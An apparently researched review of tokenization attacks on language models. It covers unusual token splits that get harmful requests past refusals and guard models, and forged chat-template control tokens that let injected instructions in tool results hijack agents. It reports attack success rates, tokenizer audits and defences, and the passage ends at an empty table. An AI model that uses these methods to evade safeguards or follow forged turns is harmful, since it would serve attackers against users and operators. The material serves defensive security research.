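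The chosen tokenizations also raised the score on all three models for two other collections of harmful requests. The score rose by smaller factors than before, but the models had already complied more often with the canonical versions. The same tokenizations also got more harmful requests past guard models.

### Why reading survives better than refusal

Geh and colleagues attribute their result to the difference in scale between pretraining and refusal training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict so much text that it comes to associate a word's meaning with many of the word's possible splits. Developers then use far less data, all in canonical tokenization, to teach it to refuse, so it learns to refuse harmful requests in fewer tokenizations than it can understand. The researchers conclude that a full remedy may require developers to build safety into pretraining.

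*Broken Tokens?* gives post-training a larger role. The researchers compared models at successive stages of development, giving each one instructions with one token per character. Models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text, and at best 32 per cent of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations.

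To find out which part of this stage matters, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model several times, changing one thing each time. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the share of common words to 79 per cent. The share was 7 per cent without the template that separates the instruction from the answer, and 18 per cent when they kept the template but filled it with two halves of a continuous passage. The model has to learn that its answer is a separate turn, which need not imitate the style of the text before it.

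They also asked the models to repeat a word given in an unusual split. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the chat version 92.0 per cent. When asked to choose the misspelt word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correct word in an unusual split, both performed close to chance, at 48.2 and 55.8 per cent. So the models recognise the word but take the split for a spelling mistake. A pretrained model continues in the same apparently misspelt style, while a chat model answers normally.

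The two accounts are therefore compatible. Models learn to read unusual splits during pretraining and to answer them fluently during instruction tuning. Jain and colleagues found signs of both in copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. They compared the model's internal vectors at the end of a prompt for canonical and alternative splits. The difference shrank during pretraining in every layer they report except the last, where it grew. The share of programming problems that the model solved from alternative splits rose slowly in pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Its score on canonical prompts rose at the same points, however, so part of the jump came from the model getting better at programming.

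But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also uses little data in canonical form, and the fluency it teaches carries over to unusual splits. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can answer fluently by detecting only where a new turn begins, and the control tokens that mark the turn stay the same however the words are split. But to refuse, it has to identify what the request is about, which depends on the words the attacker has split. Neither team tested this idea, but work on altered text gives it some support.

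Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, studied requests whose characters an attacker has changed, for instance by putting spaces inside words. The tokenizer then splits the words differently, so the model again has to read familiar words in unfamiliar pieces, although the token sequence is canonical for the altered text. They measured refusal at the first word of the answer by subtracting the highest score the model gives to an opening such as "Sure" from the highest score it gives to one such as "Sorry". Across five model families, inserted spaces turned this measure from refusal to compliance for 80 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests that the model had initially leaned towards refusing. Of 167 answers where this happened, 48 per cent contained harmful content, so the first word is an important sign of what follows but doesn't determine it.

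Two of their findings are relevant to the explanations. Pretrained models showed only a weak preference for refusing, 1.6 to 2.6 on this measure, while the chat versions of the same models scored 9.0 to 15.7. This confirms that post-training creates most of the refusal. When they altered a single word per request, altering a word that conveyed the danger worked better than altering a neutral one. After 200 attempts per request, attack success was 16 to 28 percentage points higher for the dangerous words on six models. They counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases. When a language model judged the content instead, the advantage held on only four of the six.

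Li and colleagues also scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets used to teach refusal, looking for inserted spaces, digits in place of letters and random capitals. They found no deliberately fragmented prompts. The scanner caught every planted example with at least ten inserted spaces but only 30 per cent of those with three, so it could have missed lightly altered prompts. The companies that made the tested models do not publish their refusal data, so the public datasets are only a stand-in.

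Alternative tokenizations can bypass factual edits as well as refusals. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) examined models from which researchers had removed or replaced particular facts by adjusting a small part of the weights. Of the alternative tokenizations tested, 38.6 per cent brought back the original answer. This paper too attributes the failure to developers making and testing the correction only on the canonical tokenization.

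### Training on unusual splits

If the cause is a gap in the training data, the obvious remedy is to fill it. Li and colleagues used two methods to train their five models to refuse harmful prompts, producing 55 trained versions in all. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce refusals, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the versions that tested the remedy, half of the harmful training prompts contained the same kinds of alteration as the attack.

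They then attacked the models with 200 other harmful requests, trying up to 200 random alterations of each. They measured over-refusal as the share of 250 risky-sounding but harmless prompts that the model refused. The table shows the configurations they chose for three of the models.

| Model and training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 37.0% | 7.2% |
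| with supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 8.4% |
| with DPO | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 35.0% | 11.2% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| with DPO | 28.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no extra training | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 66.8% |
| with DPO | 18.0% | 5.6% |

The only large fall in attack success was on Gemma, but that model also refused two thirds of the safe prompts, so it had mostly learned to refuse more of everything. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret, since the researchers say differences below ten points could come from disagreement between the language models that judged the answers. DPO did not change over-refusal, but it did not reliably reduce attack success. On Mistral, attack success ranged from 20 to 37 per cent across four repetitions with a smaller training set, compared with 35 per cent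 without extra training.

Li and colleagues read these results as showing that fragmented training prompts are necessary but not sufficient. The case for necessity is weaker than the case for insufficiency, because a larger round of supervised fine-tuning on Llama made refusals much harder to dislodge whether or not the training prompts were fragmented. This was true for both harmful and harmless requests. Their method also adjusted only a small set of added weights, and they note that training more of the model might work better.

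By contrast, a separate guard model that read each altered prompt first cut attack success from 37.0 to 10.0 per cent on Llama and from 35.0 to 7.0 per cent on Mistral, while over-refusal rose by less than one percentage point on each. The guard could do this because it still received the altered request as text.

Training on varied tokenizations of unaltered text has worked better, though only for ordinary questions. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion weights on word puzzles. After training on canonical splits, it answered 94.0 per cent correctly, but accuracy fell to 6.1 per cent when they searched for the worst split of each question. A copy trained on randomly varied splits still answered 69.6 per cent correctly under the same kind of search, with no loss on normal input. Putting ten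 solved examples with varied splits into the prompt, without training, helped much less.

Ghosh and Jyothi report a milder benefit and call it an effective mitigation, which their figures only partly support. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using up to thirty versions of each, and tested it in many languages. Accuracy rose from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent on canonical splits and from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent on random ones. But the model remained about as sensitive to the split, with a relative loss from random splits of 8.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 8.6 per cent after. Fine-tuning on thirty identical canonical copies instead increased the loss to 9.4 per cent.

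None of these teams trained refusals on many splits of unaltered harmful requests and then searched again for a split that works. That experiment would test Geh and colleagues' explanation directly. One risk of such training is over-refusal, which Li and colleagues' models showed. Baser and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Including the offending tokenizations in later corrections made the removed facts harder to recover but disturbed neighbouring facts.

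### Who can choose the split

A server that tokenizes text itself always produces the canonical split, so chat users, customers who send raw text and people who write web pages cannot choose the tokenization. They can still change the text. If they put spaces inside a word, the spaces stay in the message and the tokenizer always splits the word around them. Since chat models treat an unusual split as a misspelling, misspelt text may exploit much of the same weakness. How much a token interface adds to the risk is therefore uncertain, and it probably differs between models, as the comparison between Llama 3 and the other two suggests.

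Customers who can send token IDs, or embeddings for a whole prompt, can split the text into tokens any way they like. The search by Geh and colleagues also needs the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which they name as a limitation because many commercial services restrict access to these probabilities. This limitation is weaker for open-weight models, because a customer can run the search on a private copy and send only the resulting token IDs to the hosted one. The hosted model may have a different system prompt, however, and Geh and colleagues did not test whether a split that works on one copy also works on another when the system prompts differ. An operator can prevent customers from choosing the split by re-encoding all input, though this has some drawbacks for honest customers.

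Someone who runs the model privately gains the least from choosing the tokenization, because that person already controls the weights that produce refusals. The exception is when the goal is to recover deleted information. Baser and colleagues consider someone who downloads a model after its developer has removed private data from it, and who can easily recover that data by choosing a different tokenization.

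Geh and colleagues also tested a form of prompt injection in which an attacker intercepts a harmless request and appends instructions to it as token IDs. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and intended reply, the attack succeeded more often with tokenizations the attacker chose than with canonical ones. The attacker must act after the text is tokenized, for instance by controlling software between the user's application and the model. Someone who can only write an e-mail or web page that the model reads cannot do this.

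The models in these tests of reading and refusal all date from 2025 or earlier, even in studies published in 2026, and most have 14 billion weights or fewer. Larger models seem to read unusual splits better. On multilingual question answering, Ghosh and Jyothi measured a loss of 14.6 per cent for the Qwen3 model with four billion weights and 10.8 per cent for the one with 14 billion. Unless refusals also improve, better reading helps attackers as much as other users.

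There is slight evidence that reasoning at length before answering helps models refuse harmful requests written in altered text. In a test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B complied with 11 of 200 such requests without reasoning and with three when it reasoned first. They suggest that the model reconstructs the meaning of the request while it reasons, before it decides whether to answer. Reasoning may also help when an attacker chooses the tokenization, because the models in *Broken Tokens?* wrote in canonical tokens even when they read unusual ones. A model that restates the request in its own words would then have a normal version of it to refuse.

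## Control tokens: the reserved ID and its written form

A forged turn marker changes who appears to be making a request, whereas unusual splits change how the model reads it. If an attacker writes the characters of a control token into a web page and an agent (a model that can use software tools) fetches the page, the model may read the forged marker as the end of the tool's output and the start of a message from the user or the operator.

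Prompt injections can succeed more often when they are wrapped in the target model's own chat template. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this by hiding instructions in the data that tools return to an agent. Plain-text instructions succeeded in an average of 5.18 per cent of cases on the AgentDojo prompt injection benchmark and 15.13 per cent on InjecAgent. With the template, the averages rose to 32.05 and 45.90 per cent.

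These experiments changed two things at once, because a forged marker has characters that look like a turn boundary and, if the tokenizer recognises them, a reserved ID. An operator cannot stop strangers from writing the characters but can configure the tokenizer to encode them as ordinary tokens. How much this helps depends on how much the reserved ID, rather than the characters, makes the model follow the instruction after the marker.

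The difference is also hard to see after an attack because both versions decode to the same characters. A log that stores only text looks identical whether the model received one control token or six ordinary ones. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend that studies of template attacks report the token IDs along with the text.

### The same characters with and without the ID

Zhan and colleagues used InjecAgent to measure how much the reserved ID contributes to the attack. Each case pairs a user's task with a tool result that contains the attacker's instruction. The instruction is to take a harmful action in "direct harm" cases and to pass on the user's data in "data stealing" cases. The forged text closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn containing the instruction, and reopens the user's turn. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool the attacker named.

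The researchers prepared each case in four versions:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as control tokens.
- **Split:** the same markers reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved IDs, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are broken into enough extra pieces to equal the length of the split version.
- **Plain words:** the instruction follows a written label such as "System:", with no markers.

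The first three versions decode to identical text. The matched version is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. The researchers measured the value of the ID as

gap = success rate (matched) − success rate (split).

They ran 400 cases of each type on four open-weight models, three to five times each, and counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table gives average success rates in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

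| Model | Attack | Plain words | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
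| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the reserved ID adds 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, an attacker whose markers lack reserved IDs does worse than one who writes no markers. The extra tokens make little difference, since the matched version stays within 1.7 points of the reserved one throughout. The result also held for other samples of cases and a second inference engine. Putting the extra pieces immediately after a marker shrank the gap on Llama-3.1, but it stayed above 40 points.

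Calling the wrong tool is only the first step of an attack, so the researchers repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, which runs whole tasks and counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. Over 409 combinations of user task and attack, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. Attacks succeed less often on this benchmark, which limits how large the gap can be. On the banking tasks with Llama-3.1, attack success fell from 19.1 per cent in the matched version to 6.7 per cent in the split version, so removing the IDs cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

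### When the characters are enough

Qwen3-8B is the exception in the table. With its markers split into ordinary tokens, the direct-harm attack still succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.4 per cent for plain words. Most of the attack's effect on this model comes from the text of the marker. To confirm this, Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each marker, which kept its length and number of tokens but made it slightly wrong. This lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B by 39 points. On the other four models they tested, including Qwen3-32B, the rate changed by no more than 10 points.

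Closer resemblance to the real marker raised the success rate of the direct-harm attack on Qwen3-8B and lowered it on Llama-3.1. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 20.4 per cent of the time with plain words, 39.6 per cent with an invented marker of the same length, and 74.7 per cent with the real marker's characters encoded as ordinary tokens. On Llama-3.1, the corresponding rates were 52.0, 46.1 and 40.2 per cent.

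Qwen3-8B also normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, the gap on direct harm widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The versions with reserved IDs succeeded slightly more often, while the split version's success rate fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the reserved ID makes the model treat what follows as a new turn immediately, while with ordinary tokens the model has to infer the turn from the characters, often by reasoning about them. Reasoning helps the attacker here because it leads the model to accept the forged turn, whereas it seemed to help a model refuse in the small test of altered requests described earlier.

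The other models' results are consistent with this. On Qwen3-32B, suppressing the reasoning roughly doubled the gap, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, suppression eliminated 60 to 99 per cent of successes for the versions without reserved IDs, but only 5 to 16 per cent for the versions with them. The gap barely changed because the split version had succeeded in only about 12 per cent of cases before suppression.

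### The vector behind the ID

An ID only selects a row of the embedding matrix, so Zhan and colleagues also tested the row itself. They kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1, direct-harm attacks succeeded in 98.2 per cent of cases with the original vectors and 58.4 per cent with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. The rate was 96.1 per cent with the vector of a different control token, which normally introduces a call to a built-in tool.

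The effect therefore comes from the single vector at the marker's position, and that vector need not belong to the marker the attacker wrote. On some models, ordinary tokens with similar vectors can replace the reserved one, so an operator gains less by blocking only reserved IDs. Qwen3-8B gives weaker evidence about the source of the effect because the gap on that model is already small. There, the average vector gave 76.9 per cent and another control token's vector gave 86.9 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent for the original.

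Post-training appears to create the model's response to the reserved vector. The researchers compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They could not count attacks on the untuned models, because those do not stop at the end of a turn. Instead, they took each model's score for the attacker's tool minus its score for the user's tool, and subtracted the split version's result from the matched version's. A positive number means the reserved ID favours the attacker.

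| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

All three models moved in the same direction, as one would expect if a model learns the marker's meaning from the real turn boundaries it sees in post-training. The sizes are harder to interpret. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest score after tuning but a gap of 58.6 points in actual attacks. This may be because the researchers opened every model's tool call in Qwen3's format, a format Seed-OSS-36B does not use.

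### A null result on Qwen3-8B

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that the ID made almost no difference. When they split forged markers on Qwen3-8B into one token per character, the probability that the model would produce the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Removing the angle brackets from the markers cut it to 0.05 per cent. They concluded that the attack depends on text shaped like a tag and does not require special tokens. Their claim that the attack also survives a change in how the brackets are written is weaker, because that change reduced the probability to 46.29 per cent.

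Zhan and colleagues attribute the null result to a measurement that was too close to its maximum to show the effect. When they applied the same one-token-per-character split to their own Qwen3-8B cases, the attack success rate fell by 54 points. They then followed the earlier study in keeping only cases where the forged template worked and plain words failed, and measured the probability of the attacker's tool. It fell by only 0.14 points, because it had started above 99 per cent in every case. On Llama-3.1, the same measurement fell from 95.5 to 55.7 per cent.

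The probability can stay this high while attacks fail because Zhan and colleagues forced the model's reply to begin with a tool call and measured only which tool it would name. When the split attack fails, the model often makes no tool call at all, and this method misses all of those failures. With reasoning suppressed, replies without a tool call rose from 25 to 64 per cent of the split cases for direct harm.

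The two measurements may not match exactly, however. Deng and colleagues describe theirs as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, which suggests that they did not force the opening. Their forged text also had a different structure, with a fake assistant reply followed by a fake user request. When Zhan and colleagues tried a text with this structure on Qwen3-8B, all three encodings succeeded about 94 per cent of the time. On Llama-3.1, the same text left a gap of 54.6 points. The null result may therefore be partly real for this model and this kind of forgery, even if the measurement exaggerated it.

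The reasoning setting makes that less likely. Deng and colleagues turned reasoning off by default in their main experiments, and Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B depended most on the reserved ID when reasoning was off. If the null result also came from runs with reasoning off, a measurement that wasn't already near its minimum or maximum should have shown some effect.

### Forged turns inside a user message

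Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, divided the effect differently between the reserved ID and its written form. Their defence of the same name encodes control strings in untrusted content as ordinary text, so comparing it with standard tokenization shows what the ID adds. They gave five models 296 short tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering a question about a passage. The attacker's text, at the end of the user's message, asked the model to reply with a meaningless code. In the main test, the forged text closed the user's turn, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn with the attacker's instruction.

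The tests used two system messages. The bare one stated only the task. The defensive one also said that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Bare: no marker | Bare: marker as text | Bare: marker with ID | Defensive: no marker | Defensive: marker as text | Defensive: marker with ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
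| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Average | 62.4 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 69.9 |

The marker's appearance raised the success rate by 30.4 points over the bare instruction, and the ID added only another 7.1. Without the ID, slightly misspelt markers worked as well as correctly written ones, at 93.0 per cent, so the general look of a turn boundary is enough. When the researchers deleted the control strings, the attack still succeeded in 74.6 per cent of cases, 12 points more than the bare instruction. The remaining fake reply and role labels evidently looked like a conversation.

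But the 7.1 points are a poor estimate of what the ID can do. The calculation credits the marker's appearance first, so the ID can add only what remains below 100 per cent. On four of the five models, the text version already succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, so the ID could add at most two points. Nearly all of the average comes from Ministral-3-8B, where the ID added 32.8 points. This is the same problem as in the null result, except that here the ceiling is in the success rate.

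A second wording of the attacker's instruction, which posed as a verification request, left even less room for a marker to raise success, because models complied 85.0 per cent of the time without one. The marker's appearance added 7.0 points, and the ID lowered success by 1.2 points.

With the defensive message in place, the marker's appearance added about 10 points on average across the five models, and the ID added about 27. This reversal comes mainly from Llama-3.1-8B, where the ID added 48 points, and Ministral-3-8B, where it added 76. The one-sentence message stopped most attacks of every kind on Gemma-4-31B and none on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3.8-27B, the plain instruction worked better than any forged turn. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reserved boundary can take priority over a written instruction, which fits the results for two of the five models well.

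### Where the untrusted text sits

The size of the gap also depends on where the attacker's text appears. Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message, where a model normally follows instructions, so a marker adds little. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, which normally contains data, and the reserved marker could make the model treat the instruction as coming from a source other than the tool.

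Llama-3.1-8B is the only model common to both studies, and its results support this explanation. When forged turns were placed in the user's message with the bare system message, the model followed them almost every time, with or without the ID. With the defensive sentence, which instructs the model to treat that message as data, the attacks succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time with the ID and 50.0 per cent without it. In the tool result, the direct-harm success rates were 98.2 per cent with the ID and 39.7 per cent without it. The tasks and forged texts differ between the studies, so the similarity may be partly chance, but it suggests that the ID matters most when another part of the prompt already instructs the model not to follow instructions in the text.

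In the user-message experiments, removing the ID from a forged system turn raised the attack's average success rate from 46.9 to 68.0 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 25.7 to 90.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues point out that without its ID, the forged marker is just text within the user's live turn, so the instruction still reaches the model as part of the user's message. In the tool-result experiments, removing the ID made a forged system turn much less successful on Llama-3.1-8B. An operator who stops parsing control strings therefore cannot expect every kind of forgery to become weaker.

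They also forged tool results inside the user's message, on the two models whose templates have a tool role. With the bare system message, success averaged 33.1 per cent with the reserved IDs and 7.4 per cent without. The attack almost never worked on Ministral-3-8B, so the difference comes from Qwen3.8-27B. There, removing the IDs cut success from 66.2 to 14.5 per cent with the bare message and from 53.4 to 0.7 per cent with the defensive one. On this model, the reserved IDs make little difference to a forged user turn but greatly strengthen a forged tool result. Yang and colleagues argue that a model has no reason to trust a purported tool result unless control tokens mark it as one.

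Zhan and colleagues also found a gap of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested when they built the forgery only from the markers that surround tool results. These forgeries were weaker attacks than forged system turns, but some tokenizers convert tool-result markers to reserved IDs even when the operator has turned off special-token parsing.

### Roles inferred from style

Both studies found attacks that succeed without any reserved ID, and research on models' internal vectors helps explain why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers called role probes to read from a model's hidden state whose turn a token seems to belong to. In ordinary conversations, role and style go together: user turns contain questions, and reasoning turns contain analysis. To separate the two, the researchers wrapped identical web text in the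 markers of five roles, so the probes could learn only how the markers change the hidden state.

They then applied the probes to real conversations and found that the probes also responded to style. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. Removing all the markers lowered this only to 83 per cent. Wrapping the whole conversation in user markers left it at 85 per cent, so genuine user markers did not outweigh text that sounded like reasoning. Across 200 real conversations and four models, user messages placed inside genuine tool markers still registered as user text with a probability of 76 to 88 per cent.

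The probes also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, varying how the web page introduced the same command. The attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70 per cent of the time in the group where it rated the command most like user text. The introductions that produced the strongest user signal claimed that the following text came from the user. This correlation could have another cause, but in one experiment the researchers changed style directly. They put fake reasoning in the model's own style into harmful requests. Rephrasing that reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument cut attack success from 61 to 10 per cent.

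In the comparison at fixed text, changing only a marker's ID changed attack success by 39 to 66 points, so models do not ignore the markers. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors, is therefore too strong. They kept the imitation inside a genuine turn and varied how it sounded, whereas Zhan and colleagues forged the end of the turn itself. A model could rely on style within a turn and still respond strongly to a token that appears to end it.

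The choice of models may also account for part of the difference. Ye and colleagues probed Nemotron-3, Qwen3-30B and two gpt-oss models. GPT-OSS-20B obeyed almost every injected instruction in the user-message tests, even without a marker, and the marker's characters mattered most for Qwen3-8B. Ye and colleagues did not probe any of the three model families with a large ID gap.

If a model partly infers roles from style, protecting the reserved IDs is not enough to make it distinguish trusted from untrusted text. An alternative is to train the model to represent instructions and data differently. Yang and colleagues took three versions of one model from earlier research, identical except for the method of separation, and tested them. The version without separation followed forged system turns in 98.0 per cent of cases, or 66.6 per cent when the markers had no reserved IDs. ASIDE, which separates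 instructions from data in the model's embeddings, reduced the success rate of every attack they tried to 0.3 per cent or less, whether or not the markers kept their IDs. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 86.1 to 74.7 per cent.

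## Text interfaces that let control tokens through

A server that accepts only text can still let users insert control tokens, as a token interface does. Chat templates write turn markers as characters, so most current tokenizers search the text for a list of control strings before byte-pair encoding. When the tokenizer finds one, it replaces the string with the reserved ID and encodes the text on either side as usual. By then the server has usually joined the template and the messages into one string, and nothing in that string shows which characters the server wrote.

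Suppose a user of the toy model types "cat", then the characters of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then "at". The tokenizer encodes this message as 5, 7, 4. The server adds its own markers around the message, making the prompt 6, 5, 7, 4, 7. It would build the same sequence if the assistant had already answered "at".

Yang and colleagues state the condition that a safe encoder must meet. If C is the set of reserved IDs that the template uses, then

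E(t) ∩ C = ∅, for every text t that an attacker can choose.

An ordinary tokenizer fails on the simplest possible t, the written form of a control token.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this flaw to SQL injection, an old weakness of websites, in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type characters that end the data and begin a new command. Karpathy advised that tokenizers should never create control tokens from strings, and that separate code should insert the reserved IDs. He guessed that about half of existing code had bugs of this kind.

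OpenAI had made the same comparison earlier, when it published ChatML, its format for chat prompts. According to *Prompt injection attack on GPT-4*, an article by the security company Robust Intelligence, OpenAI warned that the plain-string version "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax".

The comparison with SQL injection holds for the tokenizer because in both cases a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string, and a parser then treats some of the untrusted text as syntax. The same fix works for both. A parameterised query sends the command, with placeholders, separately from the user's data, so the database never parses the data as a command. A server can likewise encode messages separately from the template's markers.

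The comparison with SQL injection fails once the tokens reach the model. A database cannot execute data it receives through a parameterised query, whatever the data contains. A model processes instructions and data in the same way, as tokens from which it predicts the next one. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. He recommends limiting what the system can do if an injection succeeds.

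Karpathy was writing about control tokens and David C about prompt injection in general, so the two positions are compatible. Separate encoding can stop text from becoming a reserved ID, but it can't stop a model from following a forged turn made of ordinary tokens, which happened in 92.8 per cent of cases in the user-message experiments described earlier. A forged marker with a genuine ID can also fail, because it only changes what the model is likely to do, whereas an injected database command runs whenever the parser accepts it. Gemma-4-31B followed forged system turns of that kind in just 8.8 per cent of cases.

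### Two audits of popular tokenizers

The usual remedy is to turn on split_special_tokens, a setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library that makes the tokenizer encode control strings as ordinary text. Simon Willison (2024), in a note on Karpathy's post, showed its effect on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. With the setting on, the written marker for the assistant's turn becomes six ordinary tokens instead of one reserved ID. The setting has existed since August 2023 but is off by default.

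Two research teams measured how much the setting protects, and their figures are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the repository's own code, leaving 256. They ran test conversations through each template to find which control tokens it used. They then put the written forms of those tokens into a user message, alone, inside sentences, repeated, and in other Unicode forms.

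All 256 tokenizers converted at least one of these strings into its reserved ID. With split_special_tokens on, 145 of them (56.6 per cent) still did.

When Yang and colleagues repeated the test through the library's function for filling in chat templates, 99.6 per cent of the tokenizers still produced reserved IDs from the user's text. Karpathy and Willison had both suggested that this function might avoid the problem, though Willison wanted confirmation.

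The split_special_tokens setting fails because it affects only tokens labeled as special, and developers choose whether to apply that label when they add a token to a vocabulary by hand. Turn markers nearly always have the label, but the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning often do not. One plausible reason is that software commonly drops special tokens when it decodes an answer, and an agent program needs the tool markers to find the calls.

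Zhan and colleagues looked for these markers in chat models. They went down Hugging Face's list in order of downloads until they had 400 models that met their conditions, so their sample reaches further down the list than the first one. Many of these models share a tokenizer configuration, and the 400 models have 67 distinct configurations between them. In 33 of the 67, which cover 255 of the models, the setting left between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers intact, with a median of 4.

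The 255 here is the number of affected models, while the other audit's 256 is its sample size. The share of models affected was 56.6 per cent in the first audit and 64 per cent in the second. Counted by configuration, the second share is 49 per cent, because affected configurations are each used by more models on average than unaffected ones. Neither team weighted its results by the number of users.

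The two definitions also differ. Yang and colleagues counted only tokens that the template itself wrote during their test conversations. Zhan and colleagues counted any tool or reasoning marker that a message could insert into a prompt where the template would not have put it. Neither figure covers models whose tokenizers need custom code.

The results differ widely between developers. The table gives the first audit's results with the setting on. The counts of affected models are calculated from the percentages that Yang and colleagues report.

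| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Still convertible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 50 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 13 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 3 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 67 | 50.8% |

Several of these groups are too small to show much about a developer's general practice, but the second audit found the same pattern. The setting leaves 6 tool or reasoning markers intact in Qwen3, 10 in GLM-4.5 and 13 in DeepSeek-V3.1, and none in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 or OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Operators can therefore rely on the setting to keep reserved IDs out of messages when they run these Llama models, but not when they run Qwen3.

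The gap matters most for agents, because strangers' text usually enters their prompts through tool results. However, on the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested, forgeries built only from these markers had success rates 18 to 51 percentage points lower than forged system turns.

### Deleting, masking and escaping

An operator can also search each message for control strings before tokenization and alter any matches. Yang and colleagues compared three such sanitizers. One deletes the string, one replaces it with a placeholder, and one swaps its characters for full-width Unicode look-alikes, which remain readable but don't match the control strings in the tokenizer's table.

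All three changed accuracy on ordinary tasks by at most half a point. They hurt performance only when a message is about control strings, as when a developer asks a model to explain a log of a broken prompt. To measure this, the researchers built 200 test items, each a short transcript containing the model's own control strings. The model had to copy the transcript, name the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the transcript with the markers blacked out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models.

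| Treatment of control strings | Copy | Name first | Count | Black out | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
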